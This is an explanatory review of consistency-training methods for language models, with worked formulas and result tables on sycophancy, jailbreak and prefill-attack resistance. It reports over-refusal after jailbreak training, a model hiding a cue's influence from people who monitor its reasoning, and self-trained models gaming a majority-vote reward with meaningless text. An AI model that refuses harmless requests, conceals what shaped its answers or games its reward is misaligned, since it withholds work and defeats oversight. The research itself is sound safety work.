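The tests should include rules that the training left out, questions with no single right answer, and prompt changes that ought to alter the reply, such as adding a peanut allergy to a recipe request. Researchers should repeat the experiment with models of several sizes and with both sycophantic and non-sycophantic starting models.

If Pres and colleagues are right, the consistency copy should do better than the second copy at every model size, including on rules left out of its training. If ordinary training is enough, the second copy should match it, or the gap should close as the models grow. If the selective approach is right, which copy does better should depend on how the starting model behaved. The salary question would be the hardest test for ordinary training, because a model can give Daniel and Danielle different figures even when each reply is acceptable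 on its own.

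## Training a model to ignore irrelevant framing

Suppose a model multiplies correctly when a user only asks for a product, but gets it wrong when the user also suggests a wrong answer. A developer can train the model to behave the same way on the plain question (the clean prompt) and on the question with the irrelevant suggestion added (the wrapped prompt). Several methods train on such pairs, and they differ mainly in what has to match between the two prompts.

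Consistency alignment training, an earlier method from 2024, used paraphrased instructions instead of added cues. It fine-tuned a model on several wordings of each instruction, then rewarded the replies that the model itself judged better. A developer who adds a cue can assume that the reply to the clean prompt is the one to keep, but has no such basis for choosing between replies to two paraphrases.

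### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest of these methods, known as BCT. "Bias" here means a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer. For one arithmetic question, the steps are:

1. Write the clean prompt, "What is 17 × 24?"
2. Have the current model answer it. Suppose it replies "408".
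3. Check that the answer is acceptable, and drop the question if it isn't.
4. Add a cue to make the wrapped prompt, "I think it's 398. What is 17 × 24?"
5. Fine-tune the model to reply "408" to the wrapped prompt.

The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{clean}}\mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

where $y_{\text{clean}}$ is the saved reply. If the model gives "408" a probability of 0.3 after the wrapped prompt, the loss is $-\ln 0.3\approx1.20$. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05.

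Chua and colleagues skipped the check in step 3. They trained on every clean answer, right or wrong, so they needed no answer key. The check comes from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply. For their jailbreak training, they kept only requests that the model refused in clean form and answered in wrapped form. Without this check, the model would also learn to repeat its bad clean answers when the prompt is wrapped. That does little harm if the model gives the wrong answer to 17 × 24, because it would probably have given the same answer anyway. But a model that already complies with a harmful request would learn to comply with the jailbreak too.

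If the user's suggestion is always wrong in training, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, so the suggestion would still influence its answer. Chua and colleagues picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right, whereas Irpan and colleagues used only wrong suggestions in their sycophancy training. Both teams tested with wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to avoid the user's option would have scored well. A tester can catch this by including questions where the user is right.

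#### How far the training carries over

Chua and colleagues used BCT to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of use, on 10,000 pairs in which the user suggests an answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions, answered by the model itself, to preserve its ability to follow instructions. As a control, they trained another copy on its own replies to clean prompts. They then tested the original model and both trained copies on datasets left out of training.

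For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| An earlier example gives the wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
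| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A black square marks a wrong option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The two options swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight cues left out of training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT nearly removed the effect of the cue it trained on and reduced the effect of most of the others. The control accounts for 5 of the 16 points gained on the untrained cues, so part of the benefit came from training the model on its own text. Training with 64 phrasings of the user's suggestion reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% when training used only one phrasing.

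BCT hardly reduced the effect of option order. Every question lists its options in some order, so this cue has no clean prompt. BCT also failed to make answers agree across paraphrases. Over ten wordings of each question, the entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, for both BCT and the control. Pres and colleagues hope that training a model on some consistency rules will make it follow others, and these results are early evidence on that question. BCT carried over to other cues that push the model towards an answer, but not to rewording, where the prompt contains nothing extra to ignore.

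### Matching the internal calculation

Irpan and colleagues also proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which leaves the reply alone and works on how the model processes the prompt. A language model passes a prompt through many layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer reads and adds to. ACT trains the model to produce the same activations for both prompts:

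$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for token $t$ after layer $l$, $\theta$ is the model as it trains, and $\theta_0$ is the model before training. If each list had only two numbers, $(2, 1)$ for the clean prompt and $(2.5, -1)$ for the wrapped one, the squared distance between them would be $0.5^2+2^2=4.25$. The loss averages this squared distance over layers and tokens.

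The clean activations come from the original model, so they stay fixed. If they could change, training could also reduce the distance by making the model process the clean question as if the user had suggested 398.

ACT compares activations only over the longest ending that the two prompts share. In "I think it's 398. What is 17 × 24?", that ending is the whole question. The suggestion still affects the activations there, because each token can draw on the ones before it, and ACT trains the model to remove this effect. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching activations at every position, but the model's behaviour diverged, and training on the shared ending was more stable. If the user instead writes "What is 17 × 24? I think it's 398", the prompts share little more than the marker that ends them, leaving ACT little to compare. ACT was therefore less effective against jailbreaks that add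 text at the end, though it still reduced them.

#### The patching test

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean prompt, then substituted them at every layer and every prompt token while the model read the wrapped prompt. This patching raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it to 65%.

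A product can't rely on patching, because it would first have to work out the clean version of each user's message. ACT is meant to train the same effect into the model. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT reached 64%, compared with 86% for the patched model, perhaps because training only brings the activations closer to those from the clean message and covers only the ending that the two messages share.

ACT and BCT seem to change a model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as it trained the model to give the same reply to both. ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to give both prompts the same reply without processing them in the same way.

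### What the two methods gain and cost

Irpan and colleagues compared the methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, with its reasoning turned off. They also tested two baselines. Direct preference optimisation used the model's clean reply (such as "408") as the preferred answer and its current reply to the wrapped prompt ("398") as the rejected one. The other baseline fine-tuned the model on stale data, meaning suitable replies written earlier, mostly by older models.

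The sycophancy results for two of the models were:

| Training | Gemma 3 27B avoids sycophancy | Gemma 3 27B on MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash avoids sycophancy | Gemini 2.5 Flash on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Stale data | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

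Both consistency methods worked well on Gemma 3 27B. Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with, and BCT improved it by about 3 points. ACT's 0.7-point gain on Gemini was within the margin of error, and the model's MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Preference optimisation made Gemini more sycophantic, but it was the best method on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, where it reached 72%. The best method for a small model may therefore not suit a large one.

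#### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

Training against jailbreaks can cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues therefore measured both the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless requests that the model answered, using two test sets for each. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
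|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT and ACT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Stale data | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from about one in sixteen to about one in four. ACT caused fewer extra refusals but let through far more attacks. Using both gave almost the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT term had a very small weight.

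The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The sample was also small, at 191 requests, and the 95% interval for BCT runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, to compare the methods in isolation. They expect adding harmless examples that look harmful to reduce the refusals, but didn't test this.

#### Does stale data matter?

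Irpan and colleagues distinguish two problems with old training replies. In specification staleness, the developer has changed the rules for the model, but the saved replies still follow the old ones. In capability staleness, a weaker model wrote the replies, and training on them makes the new model worse.

BCT largely avoids specification staleness because the developer generates new clean answers for training. If the developer changes how the model should decline a request, the new training targets will reflect the change, as long as the current model already follows it.

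The evidence on capability staleness is mixed. In the sycophancy experiment, training on stale replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiment, the stale replies came from the previous generation, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models trained on stale data there let through more attacks than those trained with BCT but refused fewer harmless requests, a balance that some developers would prefer. Across three models, MMLU scores after jailbreak training were only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stale data than with BCT.

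Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been too recent for training on its replies to do much damage. Another possibility is that a refusal contains little reasoning for a weaker model to get wrong. Either way, the results are a good reason not to train on GPT-3.5's answers, but they don't show that training on a recent model's replies is harmful.

### Correcting the model's own replies

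BCT saves its target replies before training starts, so the model practises continuing good replies that it may no longer write once training has changed it. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *The Personality Illusion*) instead correct the replies that the model writes as it trains. "On-policy" means that the training replies come from the current version of the model.

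At each step, the model answers the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, then gives the probability that it would have written each of the same tokens. For token $y_t$, the difference is

$$\delta_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{wrapped}})-\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Suppose the model answers "398", to which it gives a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it 0.01. Then $\delta=\ln 60\approx4.1$, and training makes "398" less likely. If the model had answered "408" with a probability of 0.4 and the frozen copy gave it 0.95, $\delta$ would be about −0.9, and training would make "408" more likely.

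Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with BCT on Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b, using 14,222 pairs built from about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The models would have made some of those errors without any suggestion, and subtracting these leaves 9.7%, 5.5% and 2.4%.

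#### Attackers that adapt

For jailbreaks, the team replaced Nemotron-30B with the smaller Qwen3-4B. BCT and on-policy training were about equally good against a fixed set of attacks, and no defended model gave in to more than 4.1% of them. A difference appeared only when the team trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests. The attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of the requests against undefended models. Against BCT, it succeeded on 16.9% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and none for gpt-oss-20b, compared with at most 1.2% against on-policy training. These detailed results are better for BCT on average than the figure in the paper's abstract.

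The same jailbreak training also affected the models' other abilities:

| Model and test | Before | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions (IFEval) | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |

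After BCT, gpt-oss-20b withstood every adaptive attack but could hardly answer any other prompts. This is a degenerate solution, one that scores well on stability but is useless. On-policy training avoided it, but Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points in mathematics and 19 in science, which is more than the phrase "minimal capability degradation" suggests.

The comparison also put BCT at an unnecessary disadvantage. The jailbreak training data came from 100 harmful requests and included none of the ordinary instructions that made up half of Chua and colleagues' data. The BCT runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the on-policy runs. They also used one saved reply per prompt, while the on-policy runs generated three to eight new ones at each step. The collapse of gpt-oss-20b may therefore be due more to this training setup than to BCT in general.

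On-policy training is slower because the model has to keep writing new replies. In the sycophancy experiment, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours in total, while six BCT runs took about 2.5 hours.

Han and colleagues also used the method to train a model to mention a relevant fact that the prompt leaves out. They gave a safety fact, such as that toddlers should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, to the frozen copy but not to the model in training. On safety topics not used in training, the method did better than fine-tuning on saved replies for two of three models and matched it for the third.

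### Matching attention weights and MLP states

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and the MLP then processes each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried matching each of these parts between clean and wrapped prompts.

Attention weights for a token sum to 1, so the researchers compared them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For MLP states, they used the cosine distance:

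$$1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two lists of numbers. For the lists (2, 1) and (2.5, −1), it is about 0.34. Doubling every number in one list would leave it unchanged but would change the squared distance used by ACT.

Attention matching cut the effect of sycophancy cues not used in training to 2% of its original size, and MLP matching cut it to 19%, on average across five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Both did substantially better than BCT. Attention matching also gave the largest improvement on jailbreaks, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

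The three internal methods failed against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply so that the model seems to have agreed already. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks, but the internal methods had almost nothing to train on, probably because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. The attacker's words come after the prompt, so the prompt's activations are the same with and without them.

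The researchers also tested conversations in which the user rejects every answer, which can make Gemma models write replies that resemble distress. BCT almost eliminated these replies, while the internal methods made them more frequent. Gautam and colleagues also obtained good results with BCT on models with trained-in faults.

#### Training on one problem and testing on another

Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem at a time and tested it for the others. Lower numbers in this table are better. The sycophancy column is relative to the untrained model, and the last column shows how much prefilling raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

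| Training | Sycophancy | Successful jailbreaks | Frustration (0 to 10) | Effect of prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| MLP matching on sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training on jailbreaks with BCT more than halved sycophancy, although the training included no sycophancy prompts, but oddly it didn't reduce jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%, with harmful requests from the same collection. The two teams used different jailbreaks and training set-ups, so it is hard to say which result a developer should expect.

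More worryingly, training the model to stay calm under repeated rejection raised the rate of successful jailbreaks from 49% to 87% (last row). Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate when a user is frustrated but not when a request is harmful. A developer who trains a model against one kind of pressure therefore needs to retest it under other kinds.

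### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

A clean reply never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it without seeing one. BCT therefore penalises a reply such as "You suggested 398, but 17 × 24 is 408", although it is a good answer to the wrapped prompt. The model might learn to follow the suggestion without mentioning it, which would be a problem for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out what influenced it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this obfuscation and proposes a method that avoids rewarding it directly.

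Their method requires only that the model show a chosen behaviour equally often with and without the cue. The developer samples many replies to each prompt and marks each reply $T=1$ if it shows the behaviour, such as answering "398", and $T=0$ if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the rate for the wrapped prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate for the clean one. Each reply to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

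$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

Suppose the model answers "398" in 40% of replies when the user suggests it and 5% when nobody does. A reply of "398" receives a reward of $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and any other answer receives $-0.35\times(-0.4)=0.14$. Once the two rates are equal, every reply receives 0. The reward depends only on the answer, so mentioning the user's suggestion doesn't reduce it.

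This method doesn't need a clean prompt, because the developer can instead pull the rates for a group of prompts towards their average. This would suit a cue such as the order of options. Imran and colleagues describe this version but didn't test it.

#### Does BCT make models hide the cue?

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option. They tested both models on very hard exam questions, with that cue and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the untrained cues, the two methods helped Llama equally. For gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced their average effect. BCT did not, largely because it made the model much more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its earlier reply.

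The team also counted how often the reply mentioned the cue in cases where adding it had switched the model's answer to the suggested option. BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models. Rate matching mostly preserved them, though they fell for gpt-oss-20b on the trained cue.

Fewer mentions of a cue don't always mean that a model is hiding its influence. The researchers sampled one reply per prompt, and the untrained models answered only 11% to 13% of the questions correctly, so some of the switches were probably due to chance. A model that BCT had freed from the cue would have no reason to mention it in those cases. But chance switches can't easily explain the results for gpt-oss-20b on cues that weren't used in training, where BCT barely changed the cues' average effect but mentions fell sharply. This is the study's best evidence that BCT can teach a model to hide an influence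 instead of removing it.

Rate matching used 64 training questions, while BCT used 2,048 and needed about 2,000 to have a clear effect. However, rate matching sampled 128 replies to each of the two versions of a question, or 16,384 in all, so it suits a developer with few good questions and plenty of computing power.

### Choosing a method

BCT is a sensible place to start. It requires only sampling from a model and fine-tuning it, and Chua and colleagues' results suggest it does little damage when ordinary instructions make up half of the data. Their model's accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's fell to 61.1%, so the small loss probably came from fine-tuning in general.

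The other methods suit more particular needs:

- On-policy training is worth its extra cost when attackers can keep adapting to the model.
- Matching activations, attention weights or MLP states is an option when the cue is in the prompt, most of the text is shared, and the developer has access to the model's internals. In the Gemini results, ACT suited a developer who cared more about avoiding refusals than about stopping every attack.
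- Rate matching is the better choice when people monitor the model's reasoning, or when no clean prompt exists.

Combining methods hasn't helped so far. Irpan and colleagues tried BCT and ACT together, and Gautam and colleagues tried both alternating between methods and running them one after another.

### How failure shows

Over-refusal is the easiest failure to measure, but a developer who tests only harmful requests can miss it. The test needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and someone should read the replies as well as count refusals. The judge model that Irpan and colleagues used to detect unnecessary refusals matched their judgements on only 79% of a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

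A model can also learn to ignore details that matter. Chua and colleagues found a sign of this on tasks where the user wants the model to repeat a mistake, such as copying a sentence with its errors intact. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues warn that their training may have made models less attentive to detail in ways their tests didn't cover. A tester can check for this by replacing the irrelevant cue with a relevant detail, such as a peanut allergy in a recipe request.

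The third failure is that the training may not carry over to new cues. A developer should hold out several kinds of cue from training and report the result for each one, because an average can hide worse results on one cue, as BCT's average for gpt-oss-20b would have done. The held-out cues should work in different ways, such as a suggestion from the user, a misleading pattern in the examples, and an inserted earlier answer, because a model that resists only new phrasings of "I think it's 398" has learned to ignore just one kind of sentence.

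## Training answers to different questions to fit together

A developer can train a model to ignore irrelevant framing by using its reply to the clean prompt as the target. When the questions themselves differ, the developer has no such target. Suppose a model tells one user that a shop opens on Sundays and another that the shop is closed every weekend. At least one answer is wrong, but a developer who doesn't know the shop's hours can't tell which. The developer could keep the first answer and change the second to match, but if the shop is closed every weekend, both answers would then be wrong. Training therefore has to work on sets of answers.

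### Three forms of the objective

Pres and colleagues give three ways to formulate such training. In each, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training score, and $\phi$ is 0 when a group of answers follows a rule and −1 when it breaks that rule.

The strictest form is a hard constraint:

$$\max_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\phi]=0$$

The published formula omits "= 0", but the appendix makes clear that Pres and colleagues intend it. Since $\phi$ is never positive, the model must keep the rule every time. Ordinary training can't enforce this, because it improves a model in small steps and an all-or-nothing requirement gives those steps no direction. Pres and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule when the model answers, by sampling several sets of answers and discarding those that break it. This leaves the model unchanged, and it works only if the software has the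 related questions, but a user who asks about Sundays usually asks nothing else.

The soft form is the weighted sum $\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$. A developer can optimise it by reinforcement learning, with $\phi$ as a reward for the whole group of answers. If the two answers about the shop contradict each other, both lose a point, and the reward doesn't indicate which one was wrong.

The remaining form moves the model towards the nearest consistent behaviour:

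$$\max_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\min_{q\in Q}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\right]$$

$Q$ is the set of answer distributions that never break the rule, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's distribution $p_\theta$ is from one of them. Pres and colleagues print a plus sign before this distance, both here and in a variant in their appendix. The sign should be a minus, because their text describes minimising the distance, and a plus inside a maximisation would reward the model for moving away from consistency.

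Suppose the model says in 80% of runs that the shop opens on Sundays, and in 60% that it is closed every weekend. If it answers the questions separately, 48% of the pairs of answers clash. The nearest consistent distribution excludes those pairs and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The model says that the shop opens on Sundays in 62% of the remaining pairs, and that it is closed every weekend in 23%. If fine-tuning on these pairs reproduced those rates exactly, clashes would fall to 14%, and a second round would reduce them to 6%. Some clashes would remain because the model still answers the questions separately. The remaining answers could also be wrong, since the calculation doesn't use the shop's actual hours.

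#### When declining everything wins

A model that declines every question never contradicts itself. We can compare three models under the soft form, taking $\mathcal{L}$ to be the share of questions a model gets right.

| Model | Accuracy | Average $\phi$ | Total at $\lambda=1$ | Total at $\lambda=3$ | Total at $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but often contradicts itself | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −5.20 |
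| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful and rarely contradicts itself | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The model that often contradicts itself scores lower than the one that always declines once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7, where $0.8-0.3\lambda$ falls below zero. The steadier useful model scores higher than the one that always declines until $\lambda$ reaches 15. But training doesn't necessarily find the highest-scoring model, and declining everything may be easier to learn than making thousands of answers agree. A hard constraint is stricter than any fixed $\lambda$, because it rules out every model that ever contradicts itself.

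If consistency training comes after ordinary training, Pres and colleagues recommend a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The ordinary score can also penalise needless refusal. With a penalty of 0.5 in the example, a model that declined everything would beat the first model only if $\lambda$ exceeded 4.3.

### Training a model to endorse its own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give this example of a gap between a model as generator, which produces an answer, and as validator, which judges it. (They are not the team that tested robot policies.)

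If a test only asked a model whether each of its answers was correct, a model that always said "correct" would score 100%. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. For some tasks, they randomly asked the generator for either a correct or a deliberately wrong answer, and the validator had to identify which it was. For others, the validator chose between the generator's text and an alternative, in random order. A validator that ignores the text scores about 50% on either test. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 75.8% and Alpaca-30B, a small open model, scored 59.9%.

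Their training method has four steps:

1. Have the model answer a question.
2. Have the same model judge the answer.
3. Keep the pair only if the judgement fits the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on both halves of the pairs that remain.

The fine-tuned model then produces the data for another round. This is a version of moving towards the nearest consistent distribution, since the developer filters the model's own output and trains on what is left.

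The table shows results for Alpaca-30B, averaged over six tasks that include arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style. The accuracy averages are calculated from the results for each task. GPT-4 graded the generator's answers on three of the tasks.

| Training | Generator and validator agree | Generator accuracy | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
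| All pairs, without filtering | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| Consistent pairs, round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Consistent pairs, round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Consistent pairs, round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

The starting figure is higher than 59.9% mainly because the model reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks in this experiment. The result is convincing because training on the model's own text had almost no effect in the unfiltered control, where Li and colleagues kept the inconsistent pairs. Agreement also rose on material left out of training, for example from 66% to 87% on new writing styles.

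Accuracy rose because consistent answers were more likely to be correct. On arithmetic, 83% of the generator's answers in the consistent pairs were correct, compared with 66% before filtering. For the smaller Alpaca-7B, filtering raised that share only from 39% to 43%, and the trained generator became no more accurate. In the third round, agreement rose by another point, but the generator's average accuracy fell by almost four points. Most of this drop came from a task that involves changing one number in an equation, on which accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5%.

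#### Ranking all the possible answers

Li and colleagues judged only answers that the generator had produced. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) took a range of candidate answers and measured the correlation between how strongly the model favours each one as generator and as validator. They found, for example, that "fruit" was Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

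To raise it, they take two candidate answers, $w$ and $l$, where the generator clearly favours $w$, and train the validator to favour it too:

$$\text{loss}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln p(\text{Yes}\mid w)-\ln p(\text{Yes}\mid l)\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The method raised the correlation by an average of 0.318 across models and tasks. For Gemma-2-2B on questions about categories, it raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.94, while an adapted version of Li and colleagues' fine-tuning lowered it to 0.73.

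However, the generator's ranking partly reflects how often people write a word, so it may place "dog" above "mammal" for a poodle, though both are right. Suppose the validator gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.95 for "mammal". With $\beta=1$, the loss is 0.72. Lowering the probability for "mammal" to 0.50 reduces the loss to 0.44, so training can reward the model for becoming unsure of a correct answer.

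The results for Gemma-2-2B fit this concern. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the validator went from accepting 63.7% of correct answers to accepting 39.8%. The generator's score for how highly it ranks the right answer fell from 52.8 to 9.6 out of 100. Rodriguez and colleagues call the loss of accuracy mild overall, and the two Llama models' generators lost little on these questions. But a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed Gemma's losses.

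### Training on a statement's consequences

A model that cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may answer correctly once the prompt gives the years of his birth and death. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) use this ability to draw inferences to generate training data. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them.

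The method starts from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes some statements that the seed implies and some that contradict it, then separately estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program goes through every way of labelling the statements true or false, discards the labellings that break a logical relation, and picks the most probable one that remains. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, the developer can also train the model to reject the statements labelled false.

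Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Statement | Relation to the seed | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | Seed | 0.6 |
| Australia's capital is in New South Wales | Implied | 0.3 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Contradicts it | 0.9 |

If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradicting one false, which gives $0.6\times0.3\times0.1=0.018$. If the seed is false, the other two can take any value, and the most probable combination gives $0.4\times0.7\times0.9=0.252$. The program therefore rejects Sydney and keeps Canberra. If the developer had kept every statement with a probability above one half, the model would have been trained on both cities as the capital. The program also correctly allows a statement and its contradiction to both be false.

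However, one wrong inference can make the program reject a true seed. Suppose the model is 90% sure of a true seed but wrongly claims that the seed implies another statement, to which it gives a probability of 5%. Accepting both gives $0.9\times0.05=0.045$, and rejecting both gives $0.1\times0.95=0.095$, so the program rejects both. Akyürek and colleagues tried an extra step in which the model first checks each relation. This step removed almost half of the generated statements but barely changed the accuracy.

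#### What the method gained

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, now an old model. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the model's accuracy was 71.7% when prompted with a few examples and 83.5% after training on statements it had generated itself. Without the step that chooses a consistent set of statements, accuracy was 77.5%. But training only on the seeds that the model already rated as likely gave 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method.

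They also tested the model on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. It called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs before training and 19.2% afterwards. Training on likely seeds alone again did nearly as well, at 20.4%, so much of this improvement didn't depend on reasoning about consequences. Using only contradictions reduced the rate to 12.0%.

The case for training on consequences is stronger when a developer adds new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, the model correctly answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences. With the best version of deductive closure training, which first prompted the model to recall related knowledge, it correctly answered 41.7%. With 1,000 new facts, the best version reached only 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for fine-tuning.

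The method also helped with the reversal curse, in which a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A". After training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child of a given parent in 48.3% of cases, up from 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. When the sentences paired people with descriptions, accuracy in the reversed direction stayed below 16%. Akyürek and colleagues generated only direct consequences. They warn that the method could reinforce false beliefs in some subjects, or help someone train a model on a coherent set of lies.

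### Rewarding agreement

More recent work often uses reinforcement learning instead of filtering. The model answers a question many times, and its most common answer becomes the training target, called a pseudo-label. Replies that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

Self-consistency preference optimisation, by Prasad and colleagues, instead uses the votes for direct preference optimisation. If twelve of sixteen replies give 408 and one gives 398, a reply that gives 408 becomes the preferred example and the one that gives 398 becomes the rejected example. According to Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), such methods usually ran for only one or a few rounds. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, they asked whether continuous reinforcement learning could keep improving a model without an answer key.

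Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained this way with 32 replies per problem, at first roughly doubled its accuracy on competition mathematics. On two of three training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly 75% of the level that training on correct answers reached, then collapsed while its reward rose sharply. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem.

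*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the same failure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. It gives two examples, science problems about dissolving sugar and a turning wheel. In both, the model worked out the correct result but then gave 0 as its final answer. All its replies agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

#### Why accuracy rises and then falls

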